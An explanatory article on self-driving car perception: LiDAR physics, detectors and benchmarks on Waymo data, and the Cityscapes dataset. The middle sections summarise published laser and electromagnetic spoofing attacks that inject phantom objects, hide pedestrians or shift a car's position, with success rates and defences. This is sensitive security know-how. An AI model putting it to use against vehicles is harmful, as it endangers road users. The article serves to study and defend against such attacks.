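In a small physical test, the researchers attached printed patches to one 35 mph sign. They photographed it from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 m, though a car needs to read the sign from much farther away. When they ran the photographs through four networks, the number of correct answers rose from 6 to 12 out of 16.

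MohajerAnsari and colleagues did not test an attacker who has access to the LAMDA-trained network and designs a new pattern against it. They also left adversarial training out of the comparison because they allowed only unaltered training images, so the study can't show whether it protects better than LAMDA.

LAMDA was not tested against written commands either, but it is a classifier that can only output one of 43 fixed labels, so it can't carry them out. For the same reason, it can't follow the handwritten board at the roadblock.

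## Waymo's LiDARs and the point cloud they produce

Stickers and written commands affect a car through its cameras and barely change the distances its LiDARs measure. Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi system has 13 cameras, four LiDARs and six radars, according to Waymo (2024). Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver* reports that the previous generation had 29 cameras and five LiDARs.

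In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced that it was starting driverless operation with the new system in the Ojai, an electric van. By August, the company had about 300 of these vans in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026).

### Timing an echo

The most common type of LiDAR fires a laser pulse lasting a few nanoseconds in a known direction and times the echo. The light covers the distance twice, so the distance to the object is:

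d = c × t / 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second, and t is the time between pulse and echo. Light returns from an object 100 m away after about 667 nanoseconds, and a timing error of 6.7 nanoseconds changes the measured distance by 1 m. Waymo says centimetre accuracy matters near pedestrians, cyclists and opening car doors. A distance error of 1 cm corresponds to a timing error of 0.067 nanoseconds.

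The direction of the beam turns the distance into a 3D point. If the beam points sideways by an angle a and upwards by an angle e, the coordinates are:

x = d × cos e × cos a
y = d × cos e × sin a
z = d × sin e

The echo is much weaker than the pulse. Li and Ibanez-Guzman (2020), in *Lidar for Autonomous Driving*, give a formula in which the received power is proportional to:

E × A × β × T / d²

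E is the energy of the pulse, A the area of the receiving lens, β a measure of how much light the surface reflects back, and T the share of light that gets through the air. In clear air, an object at 200 m returns a hundredth of the light it would return at 20 m. Manufacturers can't simply use a stronger laser, because eye-safety rules limit its power.

Sunlight also reaches the detector, so the electronics have to separate echoes from noise. *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (Guo, 2025) models a LiDAR that registers an echo when the signal exceeds five times the standard deviation of the noise. If it records for 4 microseconds after each pulse, long enough for an echo to return from 600 m, noise alone causes a false point for about one pulse in 9,000. With a threshold of four standard deviations, this would rise to about one in 80. A lower threshold detects fainter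 objects but adds false points.

### Pulses or a changing frequency

A frequency-modulated LiDAR emits light continuously, steadily raising and lowering its frequency. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing light has a different frequency, and the size of the difference gives the distance. If the frequency rises by 100 MHz per microsecond, the echo from a stationary object at 100 m differs from the outgoing light by 66.7 MHz.

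This type of LiDAR can also measure speed directly, because movement shifts the frequency of the echo. For a pedestrian walking towards the sensor at 1.5 m/s, the shift is about 1.9 MHz at a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres. The measured difference is then about 64.7 MHz while the frequency rises and 68.6 MHz while it falls. The average of the two gives the distance, and half the gap between them gives the speed. A pulsed LiDAR has to compare several sweeps instead, and the pedestrian moves only 15 cm between sweeps 0.1 seconds apart.

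Sunlight and light from other LiDARs disturb pulsed LiDARs much more than frequency-modulated ones. An attacker can also target pulsed LiDARs with a laser. However, frequency modulation needs expensive, high-quality lasers, and Guo describes pulsed LiDAR as the most popular type. The LiDARs in Waymo's public research data are pulsed. Waymo did not specify the method in the announcement of its new LiDARs.

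### Spinning and solid-state designs

Each beam measures one direction at a time, so the LiDAR has to measure in many directions to cover the scene. A spinning LiDAR rotates either its lasers and detectors or a large mirror. This gives a wide view and a strong signal, but Li and Ibanez-Guzman describe the mechanism as bulky and vulnerable to vibration. Hybrid designs keep the lasers and detectors still and move only a mirror or prism.

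Solid-state designs aim to remove the moving parts. A flash LiDAR, for example, lights up the whole scene at once and captures the echoes on a grid of detectors, like a camera. Its range is short because it spreads its light over a large area. Sources disagree on which designs count as solid-state. Guo includes LiDARs with tiny moving mirrors on a chip, while *Which LiDAR scanning pattern is better for roadside perception* (2025) classes them as hybrid. According to Guo, hybrid designs are in wide commercial use, but solid-state ones are immature.

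A scanning LiDAR measures different parts of the scene at different times. The roof LiDAR used to collect Waymo's research data makes a full turn in 0.1 seconds, and a car at 60 km/h travels 1.7 m in that time. Software therefore has to place each point using the self-driving car's position at the moment of measurement. This corrects the shape of a parked car, but an oncoming car still looks slightly stretched or squashed because it also moves during the sweep.

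*Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) describes the sensors that collected this data. The roof LiDAR's beams pointed between 17.6° down and 2.4° up. If it was 2 m above the ground, its lowest beam would have reached the road 6.3 m away, leaving a blind area around the car. Four short-range LiDARs, whose view reached straight down, covered this area. Waymo's new system also has short-range LiDARs, which provide distances for objects in the camera images.

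### How thin the point cloud gets

The beams spread out with distance. Beams 0.2° apart produce points about 17 cm apart at 50 m. A car 1.8 m wide gets about ten points on each scan line at that distance, and about five at 100 m. The number of scan lines that hit the car also halves, so doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the points.

*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the roof LiDAR in Waymo's data had 64 beams stacked vertically and a finer horizontal spacing of 0.1358°. The table shows roughly how many points fall on the back of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, assuming evenly spaced beams.

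| Distance | Gap between points on a line | Points per line | Lines on the car | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 6 cm | 30 | 11 | 330 |
| 50 m | 12 cm | 15 | 5 | 80 |
| 100 m | 24 cm | 8 | 3 | 20 |
| 200 m | 47 cm | 4 | 1 or 2 | 5 |

The LiDAR would record about 100 points on a pedestrian 0.5 m wide and 1.7 m tall at 25 m, but six at 100 m. If a parked car hides half of the pedestrian, the LiDAR measures only the visible half.

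Waymo says its new sensors together cover up to 500 m. At that distance, a LiDAR with the spacing in the table would put only one or two points per line on a car. The new LiDARs may have finer spacing, but distant objects are still represented by only a handful of points, and losing a few of them can make an object disappear.

### From points to boxes

A point cloud is a list of points with mostly empty space between them, unlike a camera image, which has a value for every pixel, so neural networks usually sort the points into a grid before processing them. The classic example is PointPillars, which Lang and colleagues published in 2019. Sun and colleagues used it to produce the first scores on Waymo's data.

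They divided an area of 170 × 170 m around the car into 512 × 512 squares, each 33 cm wide. Each square is the base of a pillar 6 m high, and every point falls into one pillar. Many other methods also divide the space by height, into voxels, the 3D equivalent of pixels. Voxels 33 cm high would divide the same space into about 4.7 million cells, and an average sweep of 177,000 points could occupy at most 4% of them. Newer networks save time by processing mainly the occupied cells.

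A small network then computes features for each pillar, which are numbers that describe how its points are arranged. Together, the pillars form a picture of the scene from above, with features instead of colours. An ordinary image network can then compare neighbouring pillars in this picture to find larger shapes. The points on a car often form an L, for example, because the LiDAR measures only its back and one side.

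The view from above also avoids two problems with camera images: distant cars look smaller, and nearby cars hide those behind them. From above, a car covers as many squares at 70 m as at 20 m, though the squares contain fewer points, and two cars never overlap.

In the last step, the network predicts 3D boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Seven numbers describe each box: three for the position of its centre, three for its size and one for its heading. PointPillars starts from template boxes and predicts how to adjust them. The vehicle template here is 4.73 m long. Because the network has learned the usual size of cars, it can draw a complete box around a car even if the LiDAR measured only its back. The software then removes duplicates and boxes with low scores.

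Many detectors also combine several sweeps, after correcting for the self-driving car's movement. This gives a parked car more points and may show parts of it from new angles. Moving objects leave a trail of points, which can reveal their direction. *STELLAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps a LiDAR-only version of Waymo's research detector. The detector's overall score rose from 73.3 with two sweeps to 75.7 with four, but only to 76.4 with eight. For cyclists, eight sweeps were slightly worse than four.

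A custom chip in Waymo's cars processes and combines the raw data from LiDAR, radar and cameras, according to Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026). ServeTheHome's *Waymo Sensor Fusion Processor at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the LiDAR data can be represented as a view from above or from the sensor's perspective. A network then merges the features from all three sensor types.

### Scores on the Waymo Open Dataset

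Sun and colleagues published the Waymo Open Dataset so that researchers could compare their detectors. It contains 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View, with about 12 million hand-drawn 3D boxes.

The usual measure is average precision, which combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct, over all confidence thresholds. A stricter version also reduces the credit for a box that points the wrong way. The table shows this stricter version on a scale from 0 to 100. It includes difficult objects, which are those with five or fewer LiDAR points and those that a labeller marked as hard.

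| Detector | All classes | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars (2019) | 57.8 | 63.1 | 50.3 | 59.9 |
| SAFDNet (2024), four sweeps | 77.1 | 74.9 | 77.5 | 78.8 |
| STELLAR (2026), four sweeps | 80.2 | 76.7 | 78.6 | 85.4 |

These scores come from the validation set. On the test set, STELLAR reached 81.8, ahead of the previous best of 80.2 from a detector that used 99 earlier sweeps. Li and colleagues excluded methods that combine several networks or use future sweeps, which a moving car doesn't have.

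Much of STELLAR's lead comes from its training data. The researchers work at Waymo and trained it on 50 million examples from the company's driving logs. A smaller version scored 66.8 when trained only on the public dataset and 75.7 with the additional data. The comparison therefore doesn't show that STELLAR's design is better than SAFDNet's.

Adding camera images to the LiDAR data raised the smaller version's score by only 0.8 points. But the score favours LiDAR, because it measures the accuracy of 3D boxes for three broad classes. It doesn't measure whether a car can read a sign or recognise the colour of a traffic light, which LiDAR can't do.

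A predicted vehicle box also counts as correct only if the volume it shares with the true box is at least 70% of the total volume the two cover. For a car 1.8 m wide, a box of the right size that is 35 cm too far to one side fails, even though a planner could use it to avoid the car. A score of 76.7 therefore does not mean that the detector misses a quarter of all vehicles.

The results by distance show the same effect. Sun and colleagues tested PointPillars and found that average precision for vehicles, excluding the difficult ones, fell from 82.3 within 30 m to 35.7 beyond 50 m. When they compared the boxes only from above, ignoring height, the score beyond 50 m was 64.8. The detector had found many distant vehicles in roughly the right place but misjudged their height or vertical position.

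The benchmark is too lenient in one respect, though, because it ignores labelled objects that have no LiDAR points. If a LiDAR receives no echo from a black car, the benchmark doesn't penalise a detector for missing it.

Where the training data was collected also matters. When detecting pedestrians in San Francisco, a PointPillars detector trained on data from that city scored 47.6, while one trained on data from Phoenix and Mountain View scored 29.7. The second detector had learned from about a tenth as many labelled pedestrians.

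### Maps, free space and labels

LiDAR also helps a car work out its own position. According to Automotive Dive, Waymo's system compares live sensor data with detailed maps. Software can shift and rotate the current point cloud until walls, kerbs and posts line up with the same objects on the map. This can place the car in the correct lane even where tall buildings disturb satellite signals. Parked lorries can hide some of these objects, and roadworks can change them, so the software needs enough visible, unchanged objects to find a match.

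An echo from a wall 40 m away also suggests that the pulse met nothing solid on the way. The software can combine many pulses to map the free space around the car, including the edges of objects that the detector can't name. STELLAR also learned to predict which parts of the space are occupied and where the lanes and road edges run. Other networks use the point cloud for semantic segmentation.

LiDAR also produces training data for cameras. Software can project a 3D box from the point cloud onto the matching camera image, which labels the image without anyone drawing a new box. Waymo also uses a detector to label recorded drives automatically. This detector can use later sweeps, so points recorded when the car was much closer can help it label a pedestrian at 80 m. Li and colleagues suspect that errors in these automatic labels limited the benefit of adding more data.

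### Black paint, glass, mirrors and fog

A dark surface reflects less light, so the LiDAR can detect it only at shorter distances. The received power is proportional to β / d², so the range is proportional to the square root of β. If a LiDAR can just detect a surface that reflects 80% of the light at 200 m, it can detect one that reflects 10% only up to about 70 m. Smooth black paint is even harder to detect, because it absorbs most of the light and reflects much of the rest away from the sensor.

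Glass lets most of the light through, so the LiDAR may measure the furniture behind a shop window and miss the window itself. A mirror can make an object appear in the wrong place. If a pulse hits a mirror 10 m away and then a car 15 m from the mirror, the echo takes as long as one from 25 m. The LiDAR calculates position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so it places the car 15 m behind the mirror. A wet road can reflect the beam away from the sensor, leaving gaps in the measured surface.

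Very bright reflections also cause errors. Road signs have a coating that sends light straight back to its source, and the strong reflection can distort nearby points in the cloud. Waymo says its new LiDARs avoid this distortion and penetrate bad weather better, but its announcement gives no measurements.

Fog weakens the light on the way out and on the way back. The share that survives is:

T = e^(−2 × α × d)

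Here α describes the density of the fog. With an α of 0.01 per metre, the fog lets through 37% of the light on the round trip to an object at 50 m, but only 14% at 100 m. This loss adds to the normal weakening with distance. Still, LiDAR can outperform cameras in some bad conditions, which is relevant to the dispute over camera-only driving. In Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool’s Errand*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov describes a dust storm in Phoenix in which LiDAR could identify a pedestrian while the cameras recorded almost nothing. This is a single example from a company that sells rides in cars with LiDAR, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

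Raindrops, dust and spray also return echoes, which can look like a solid object in front of the car. A pulse may hit some droplets first and then the car behind them, so Waymo's dataset includes up to two echoes per pulse. It also records each echo's strength and how much longer it lasts than a normal one. Light that scatters within a cloud of droplets returns over a longer period, and Sun and colleagues found that an echo that is both weak and long strongly suggests dust, fog or rain. Weakness alone is not enough, because deleting every weak echo would also delete distant pedestrians in dark clothes.

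## Laser attacks on nine LiDAR models and on a moving car

Raindrops and dust produce false LiDAR points, and an attacker can produce them deliberately with a laser. A pulsed LiDAR registers light as an echo if it has the right wavelength and arrives during the sensor's detection window. The simplest designs do not mark their pulses, so the sensor cannot distinguish its own light from an attacker's.

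The arrival time of a false pulse determines how far away the false point appears. If the pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fired, the LiDAR records a point 15 m away in the direction it was measuring at that moment. An attacker who controls the delay can move a point nearer or farther along the beam, but not sideways. An injection attack builds an object out of such points. A removal attack moves the points of a real object somewhere else. This works because the LiDAR usually keeps only the strongest echo, and the false pulse is stronger than the real one.

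### Early attacks on a single sensor

Petit and colleagues demonstrated the first attack of this kind in 2015 by sending a LiDAR's own pulses back to it. The false points always appeared in the attacker's direction. They never appeared closer than the attacker, because the returned light could not arrive earlier than an ordinary echo from the attacker's position.

Later teams removed this restriction by predicting when the LiDAR would fire next. The number of false points grew from about 10 in 2017 to 60 in a 2019 study by Cao and colleagues and 200 in a 2020 study by Jiachen Sun and colleagues. A real car just ahead produces about 2,000 points, so none of these attacks could reproduce all of its points. The attackers instead looked for sparse patterns that a detector would classify as a car.

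*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) reports that nearly all LiDAR spoofing research after 2017 used the same sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16. The study, presented at NDSS in February 2024, covers nine LiDARs, three from the same generation as the VLP-16 and six newer. It also covers five object detectors, of which three sort the points into a grid, one processes the points directly, and one does both. To examine the effect of training data, the team compared versions of the PointPillars detector trained on five datasets.

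### Random timing and pulse fingerprints

On the VLP-16, Sato and colleagues injected more than 6,000 points across an angle of over 80° and could draw a car, a person or a word in the point cloud. Each point was off by about 10 cm, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 cm between sweeps. The false points can form the complete rear of a car, so an attacker with this much control does not need to exploit a weakness in the detector.

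The VLP-16 was the only sensor on which the team could draw a chosen shape. The VLP-32c, from the same generation, fires two lasers at once, so its false points appeared in pairs at equal distances. The newer sensors have features that manufacturers added to stop nearby LiDARs from interfering with one another, and these also hinder attackers.

With random timing, the LiDAR slightly varies when it fires, so the attacker can no longer predict when it will fire. An error of 10 nanoseconds moves a false point by 1.5 m, so the points meant to form the flat rear of a phantom car are scattered along the beams.

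Pulse fingerprinting helps a LiDAR distinguish its own pulses from others. The Hesai XT32, the only tested sensor with this feature, sends two pulses for each measurement and probably checks the time gap between them when they return. The protection is incomplete because false pulses sometimes have the right gap by chance.

The table shows how many points the team could inject or remove on seven of the sensors. The removal figures are for an attack that does not predict the sensor's timing.

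| Sensor | Protection | Points injected | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | 5,358 |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | None | 9,711 | 8,778 |
| RoboSense Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | 4,108 |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | About 19,200 |
| Intel L515 | Random timing | 321 | About 206,000 |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | 28 |
| Hesai XT32 | Fingerprint | 113 | 113 |

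The OS1-32 uses a different wavelength from the test laser, so its low numbers are not evidence that random timing works. The Horizon's high injection figure is also misleading, because its 19,182 false points landed at random distances and looked like noise.

The team tested whether the five detectors would still detect a phantom car in such noise by simulating one at distances of up to 14 m and shifting its points by the measured errors. The detectors detected the phantom in 80 to 100% of cases without random timing, but the average fell to between 16 and 34% with it.

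The training data made a larger difference than the type of detector. With random timing, PointPillars still detected 100% of the phantoms when trained on the nuScenes dataset and 90% when trained on Lyft's, but only 16% when trained on Waymo's. The nuScenes and Lyft versions could detect a car from as few as ten of its points, so they detected phantoms even when the points were badly scattered.

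These percentages are only a rough guide because the simulation used about twice the variation that the study's formula gives for each sensor. The timing of the Helios, for example, varied by about 5 nanoseconds, which corresponds to 0.75 m, but the simulation used 1.5 m. More randomness also did not always protect better. The PointPillars version trained on the KITTI dataset accepted 2% of phantoms with the small variation of the Helios, but 60% with the largest variation tested.

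In the simulation, fingerprinting at the XT32's level reduced the injection success rate by only 3% on average. About 100 randomly chosen points from the phantom were still enough for most detectors to detect it.

### Why removal needs less precision

In 2023, Physical Removal Attacks showed how to hide an object by making its points appear very close to the sensor. Most LiDARs discard points below a minimum distance, where their measurements are unreliable, so the object disappears from the point cloud. The attack removed about 4,000 points, enough to hide a pedestrian. But it depended on predicting the LiDAR's timing, and Sato and colleagues found that it did not work on any of the newer sensors.

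One removal attack works without predicting the LiDAR's timing. It floods the sensor with pulses so quickly that one arrives during every measurement, which moves the real points to random distances or makes them disappear. Random timing is a poor defence because the attack only has to displace the real points, not position false ones accurately as it would to create a phantom car. In a physical test, the attack hid five real cars from Baidu's Apollo detector in all 100 sweeps over about ten seconds.

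Fingerprinting protected much better against removal than against injection. The attacker could corrupt only about 100 points on the XT32, and the remaining points still showed a car. The average success rate against detectors was 63% lower than on the VLP-16.

The team then simulated complete drives with the Apollo software. The simulated car approached a stationary car at 40 km/h, and the attack began when the two were a set distance apart. The table shows the number of collisions in ten drives.

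| Sensor | Attack from 10 m | From 15 m | From 17 m | From 18 to 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| VLP-32c | 1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Helios | 0 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| XT32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a gentle deceleration of 3.4 m/s², a car needs about 18 m to stop from 40 km/h. The attacks that began at 10 m probably came too late because the car had already slowed. Random timing on the Helios had reduced the attack's success against detectors by 35% on average, yet the car crashed about as often as with the unprotected sensors. On the XT32, the attack still fooled one detector in up to 32% of cases but never caused a crash, probably because the tracker filled in for missed detections.

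A manufacturer cannot defend against both removal and phantom attacks by making the detector more or less sensitive. The versions of PointPillars that recognised a car from ten points resisted removal well but were easily fooled by phantoms. The opposite was true of the versions trained on Waymo and Apollo data.

The study also did not test the LiDARs in Waymo's robotaxis, which the team could not buy, or any frequency-modulated LiDAR, so the results do not show how vulnerable those sensors are.

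### A pedestrian hidden at 60 km/h

The first study did not target a driving car, and earlier attacks on moving vehicles had worked only at speeds up to about 5 km/h. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki et al., NDSS 2025) presented a roadside system that could track the LiDAR of an approaching car from up to 110 m away.

The team tested the attack on a closed private road. A person drove the car at six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, while they tried to remove the pedestrian from the point cloud. The team reports that at 60 km/h the attack had a success rate of at least 96% until the car was 20 m from the pedestrian, which is about the distance it would need for a hard stop.

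The team made only four drives at each speed, so the 96% probably measures how consistently the attack worked during the approach, not the share of drives in which it succeeded. The measurements began 70 m from the pedestrian. A car at 60 km/h covers the next 50 m in three seconds, which is longer than many trackers keep an object they no longer detect.

The study also shows that fingerprinting is a weaker defense than earlier results suggested. A new version of the removal attack concentrates its pulses on the moments when the LiDAR is scanning the target, which makes a match with the fingerprint more likely. The attacker needs to know the LiDAR's timing only roughly. Even with fingerprinting, the attack removed over 96% of the points in the targeted area.

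The human driver in the 60 km/h test did not depend on the point cloud, so the result shows only that the pedestrian disappeared from the data, not that a self-driving car would have hit anyone. In a separate test, the open-source software Autoware drove a vehicle on a private road at night. The researchers tried to hide an inflatable car from it while it travelled at 5 km/h, a speed they chose to avoid damage. They also placed a phantom wall in its path while it travelled at up to 15 km/h, the fastest the site allowed. According to Zhang and colleagues, a wall of about 1,000 false points was enough to trigger emergency braking.

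The Autoware vehicle was also an easier target than a current robotaxi. It carried a VLP-32c, a LiDAR with neither random timing nor pulse fingerprints, and it detected objects by grouping neighbouring points rather than with a neural network.

### False points without a laser

In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) attacked LiDARs with electromagnetic interference instead of laser light. The interference can disturb the circuit that receives the echoes, the sensors that monitor the LiDAR and the parts that steer its beam. Manufacturers already test their products for accidental interference, but the researchers argue that even strict tests leave these parts exposed. According to Zhang and colleagues, the attack injected 16,000 points, compared with 4,200 for a laser attack published in 2023.

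A filter that blocks unwanted light would not help if the interference produces a false signal in the circuit behind it. Other defences that examine only the incoming light may not help either.

### Attacks on the car's position

Attackers can also disrupt the matching that gives a car its position, which may use earlier sweeps instead of a map. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DisorientLiDAR*, write the matching as a search for the rotation R and the shift t that make the following sum as small as possible:

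sum over i of wᵢ × ‖R pᵢ + t − qᵢ‖²

Each pᵢ is a point in the first point cloud, qᵢ is the matching point in the second, and wᵢ is the confidence in the match. The double lines denote the distance between the two points after the software has rotated and shifted the first cloud.

Suppose a car moves 1 m between two sweeps. Real surfaces provide 80% of the matches and correctly imply a movement of 1 m. A phantom wall that stays at the same distance from the car provides the other 20% and implies no movement. If all matches have equal weight, the sum is smallest at 0.8 m, which is 0.2 m too short. At ten sweeps per second, the error would grow to 2 m within a second unless other information corrected it.

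Real software discards matches whose points are too far apart, and a street with many walls and posts provides plenty of good matches. Earlier attacks therefore worked mainly in places with few distinctive surfaces. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) shaped a phantom surface so that its false matches all pull the position estimate in a similar direction, and varied the surface's distance gradually enough that the software kept accepting those matches.

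In simulations on three routes, this attack shifted the estimated position by at least 3 m in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a fixed phantom wall. According to an earlier analysis that Nagata and colleagues cite, an error of 0.29 m on an ordinary road, or 0.74 m on a motorway, may be enough for a car to leave its lane.

They also attacked a real sensor, a VLP-16, indoors and report a success rate of nearly 100% with three positioning programs. The rate comes from running each program 100 times on the recorded data with different random settings, not from 100 separate attacks. They expect the attack to be less effective on LiDARs with random timing or fingerprints.

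Lao and colleagues avoid this limit by removing surfaces instead of adding them. They use a material that absorbs the LiDAR's light to cover objects that are important for matching. The attack caused noticeable position errors in the Autoware software, and the team reproduced the loss of accuracy with real materials. Random timing and fingerprints don't prevent this attack, because the LiDAR receives no false light. However, to choose the surfaces, the attacker needs to know the car's route and have a copy of its matching network.

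### Simulated attacks on current detectors

Most of the hardware studies used older detectors such as PointPillars. To test newer ones, Zhang and colleagues built ATLAS, a benchmark of more than 460,000 point clouds based on 195 drives in the Waymo Open Dataset. All the attacks in ATLAS are simulated, using removal rates from the NDSS 2025 study, which tested different sensors from Waymo's.

To inject phantom vehicles, the program copied the points of real ones and inserted them 15 to 20 m in front of the car, accounting for which objects would hide others. The phantoms either moved with the car or stayed in one place on the road. To remove a real vehicle, the program deleted most or all points in a sector around it. Each attack lasted 32 sweeps, or 3.2 seconds, and alternated with equally long periods without one, so at most about half of the point clouds were altered.

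The table gives the results for five of the nine detectors. The phantoms had 500 to 1,000 points and a fixed place on the road, and the removal sector was 60° wide.

| Detector | Sweeps used | Score without attack | Phantoms detected | Hidden vehicles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 71% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 59% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
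| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

Detectors that used more sweeps generally resisted removal better and injection worse. Injection succeeded in 7 to 54% of cases and removal in 50 to 100%, depending on the detector and settings. A detector that also used camera images was not clearly safer than the others. Removal was most effective with a 20° sector. At that width, the simulation deleted every point when the attack fired, and all detectors missed at least 94% of the vehicles. With the 60° sector, a tenth of the points remained, sometimes enough to detect the vehicle.

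The scoring makes injection look less dangerous and removal look more dangerous. ATLAS follows the Waymo benchmark in counting a detection only if the detected box overlaps the correct one by at least 70%. If the detected box is slightly to one side, a phantom counts as a failed injection, although the car might brake for it, and a real vehicle counts as hidden, although the planner could still avoid it. The 2024 study counted any overlap as a detection, so its percentages are not comparable with those from ATLAS.

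Phantom detections barely lower ordinary benchmark scores, because the scores cover every object in the scene. The score of MSF-8f fell only from 74.4 to 74.1 in the test where it detected more than half the phantoms. A higher confidence threshold would not remove all the phantoms, because for most detectors and types of injection, at least a fifth of the phantom detections had a confidence above 0.7.

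Zhang and colleagues suspect that a common training method leads detectors to accept phantom objects. Developers often copy vehicles from one point cloud and paste them into another to give the network more examples. The pasted vehicles can appear in ways that are impossible in a real scan, for instance where another object should hide them, so the network may learn to accept objects that look like injected ones. The team's evidence is indirect. Giving one detector a memory of which spaces were occupied made it slightly less vulnerable to removal but usually more vulnerable to injection, so a lack of memory does not seem to explain why detectors accept phantoms.

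### Checks on shape, time and movement

A real car blocks the light that hits it and leaves a gap in the point cloud behind it, and several defences check for this gap. If many beams seem to pass through a detected car and measure the road behind it, the car is probably a phantom made of too few points. Sato and colleagues point out that the check fails if an attacker can inject a complete car, as they did on the VLP-16. The check remains more promising on newer sensors, where they could not inject a chosen shape.

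The removal attack also leaves the points in the affected area scattered at random. Software could look for this unusual pattern and warn the planner that this part of the point cloud is unreliable. The car could then slow down, but it still couldn't identify what was there.

Checks over time compare each LiDAR sweep with the previous ones. If the space 15 m ahead was empty a tenth of a second ago, a car that suddenly appears there is suspicious. So is a parked car that vanishes without driving away. However, a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van also appears suddenly, so the software must not ignore every new object until that object has appeared in more sweeps.

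A detector that uses several sweeps does not automatically make this check. In one ATLAS removal test, CenterPoint-4f, which uses four sweeps, missed about 47% of the vehicles when only the latest sweep was attacked, about 90% when all four were, and about 15% when only the three earlier ones were. The detector relied mainly on the latest sweep, which helps it recover after an attack but gives it little protection when one begins.

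Attacks on the car's position estimate are easier to check for, because wheel and inertial sensors measure the car's movement without using external light. Nagata and colleagues compare the direction and speed measured by these sensors with the LiDAR estimates. If the two differ too much, the car ignores the LiDAR position and relies on the other sensors until the attack ends. In simulation, 96% of the alarms were correct, and the system detected 97% of the errors caused by attacks.

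This can cover only a limited period, because errors in the inertial estimate also add up. At 60 km/h, a heading error of one degree moves the estimated position sideways by 0.29 m every second. The researchers say their method suppresses abrupt errors, so an attack that shifts the position slowly might stay below the threshold. The check cannot reveal a hidden pedestrian, because removing the pedestrian from the point cloud does not change the car's measured movement.

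### Recovering the real echoes

Sensor makers could also strengthen the fingerprint by using more pulses per measurement. But eye-safety rules limit the total light, so each of N pulses can have only 1/N of the power. Sato and colleagues estimate that this reduces the range by a factor of √N. A LiDAR with a 200 m range would reach only 100 m if it used four pulses instead of one.

Another option, proposed by Suzuki, Sato and colleagues (2025) in *From Lab to Road*, is to detect attacks using the full waveform, a record of how the strength of the incoming light changes over time. LiDARs already collect this for each measurement, but they normally keep only one peak, which they convert to a distance, and discard the rest. During a removal attack, the real echo is often still in the waveform, hidden by a stronger false pulse.

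Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, go further and try to restore objects hidden by jamming. Many modern LiDARs measure several directions at once. A false pulse reaches all the receivers at the same moment, while real echoes arrive at different times because the objects are at different distances. A neural network uses such differences to mark the false pulses, and the software then deletes them and picks the strongest remaining peak.

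Simply subtracting the average of the simultaneous signals works much less well, because some false pulses remain and the real echoes become weaker. In simulated attacks, this method restored at most 46% of the points to within 0.5 m of their true distance. The neural network restored 82 to 90% when it could compare several simultaneous signals, and 68 to 73% when it had only one.

The team then attacked a real LiDAR that it had developed with a manufacturer to output the full waveform. Although trained only on simulated attacks, the network recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles in stationary scenes and 73% while driving at up to 30.5 km/h. Without the defence, the detectors found almost nothing. The network processes about 32 sweeps per second on a powerful graphics card, faster than a LiDAR usually produces them.

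These are the best results so far against this type of removal, but more than a quarter of the hidden vehicles stayed hidden in the driving test, which was run at half the speed of the NDSS 2025 test. The real-world trial also did not include that study's newer removal attack or any phantom objects. Most cars could not adopt the defence through a software update alone, because their LiDARs do not send the full waveform to the car's computer.

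## The Cityscapes street scenes and pixel-by-pixel labelling

The detectors targeted in the LiDAR attacks output boxes around cars and people. Planning a path also requires knowing where the road ends, which surface is pavement and whether there is room to pass an oddly shaped object ahead. Semantic segmentation provides this information by labelling every pixel or LiDAR point.

Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues presented what became a widely used test of camera segmentation in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016). They drove through 50 cities, mostly in Germany, from spring to autumn, with a pair of cameras behind the windscreen. They left out heavy rain and snow because they thought such weather needed its own datasets and techniques.

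Annotators then drew outlines around everything in 5,000 of the images. This took more than an hour and a half per image, including checks, or at least 7,500 hours in total. They drew rough outlines on another 20,000 images, spending under seven minutes on each. When two people labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of the pixels.

The annotators used 30 classes, but the benchmark excludes the rarest and scores 19. Eight cover people and vehicles: person, rider, bicycle, motorcycle, car, bus, truck and train. The other eleven are road, pavement, terrain, vegetation, sky, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic sign and traffic light. Networks train on 2,975 of the carefully labelled images, and developers use another 500 for validation. The remaining 1,525 are test images, whose labels are kept secret. No city appears in more than one of these groups, so a network can't score well by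 memorising streets.

### Measuring the overlap

The usual score for a class is its intersection over union (IoU), which Cityscapes' *Benchmark Suite* defines as:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

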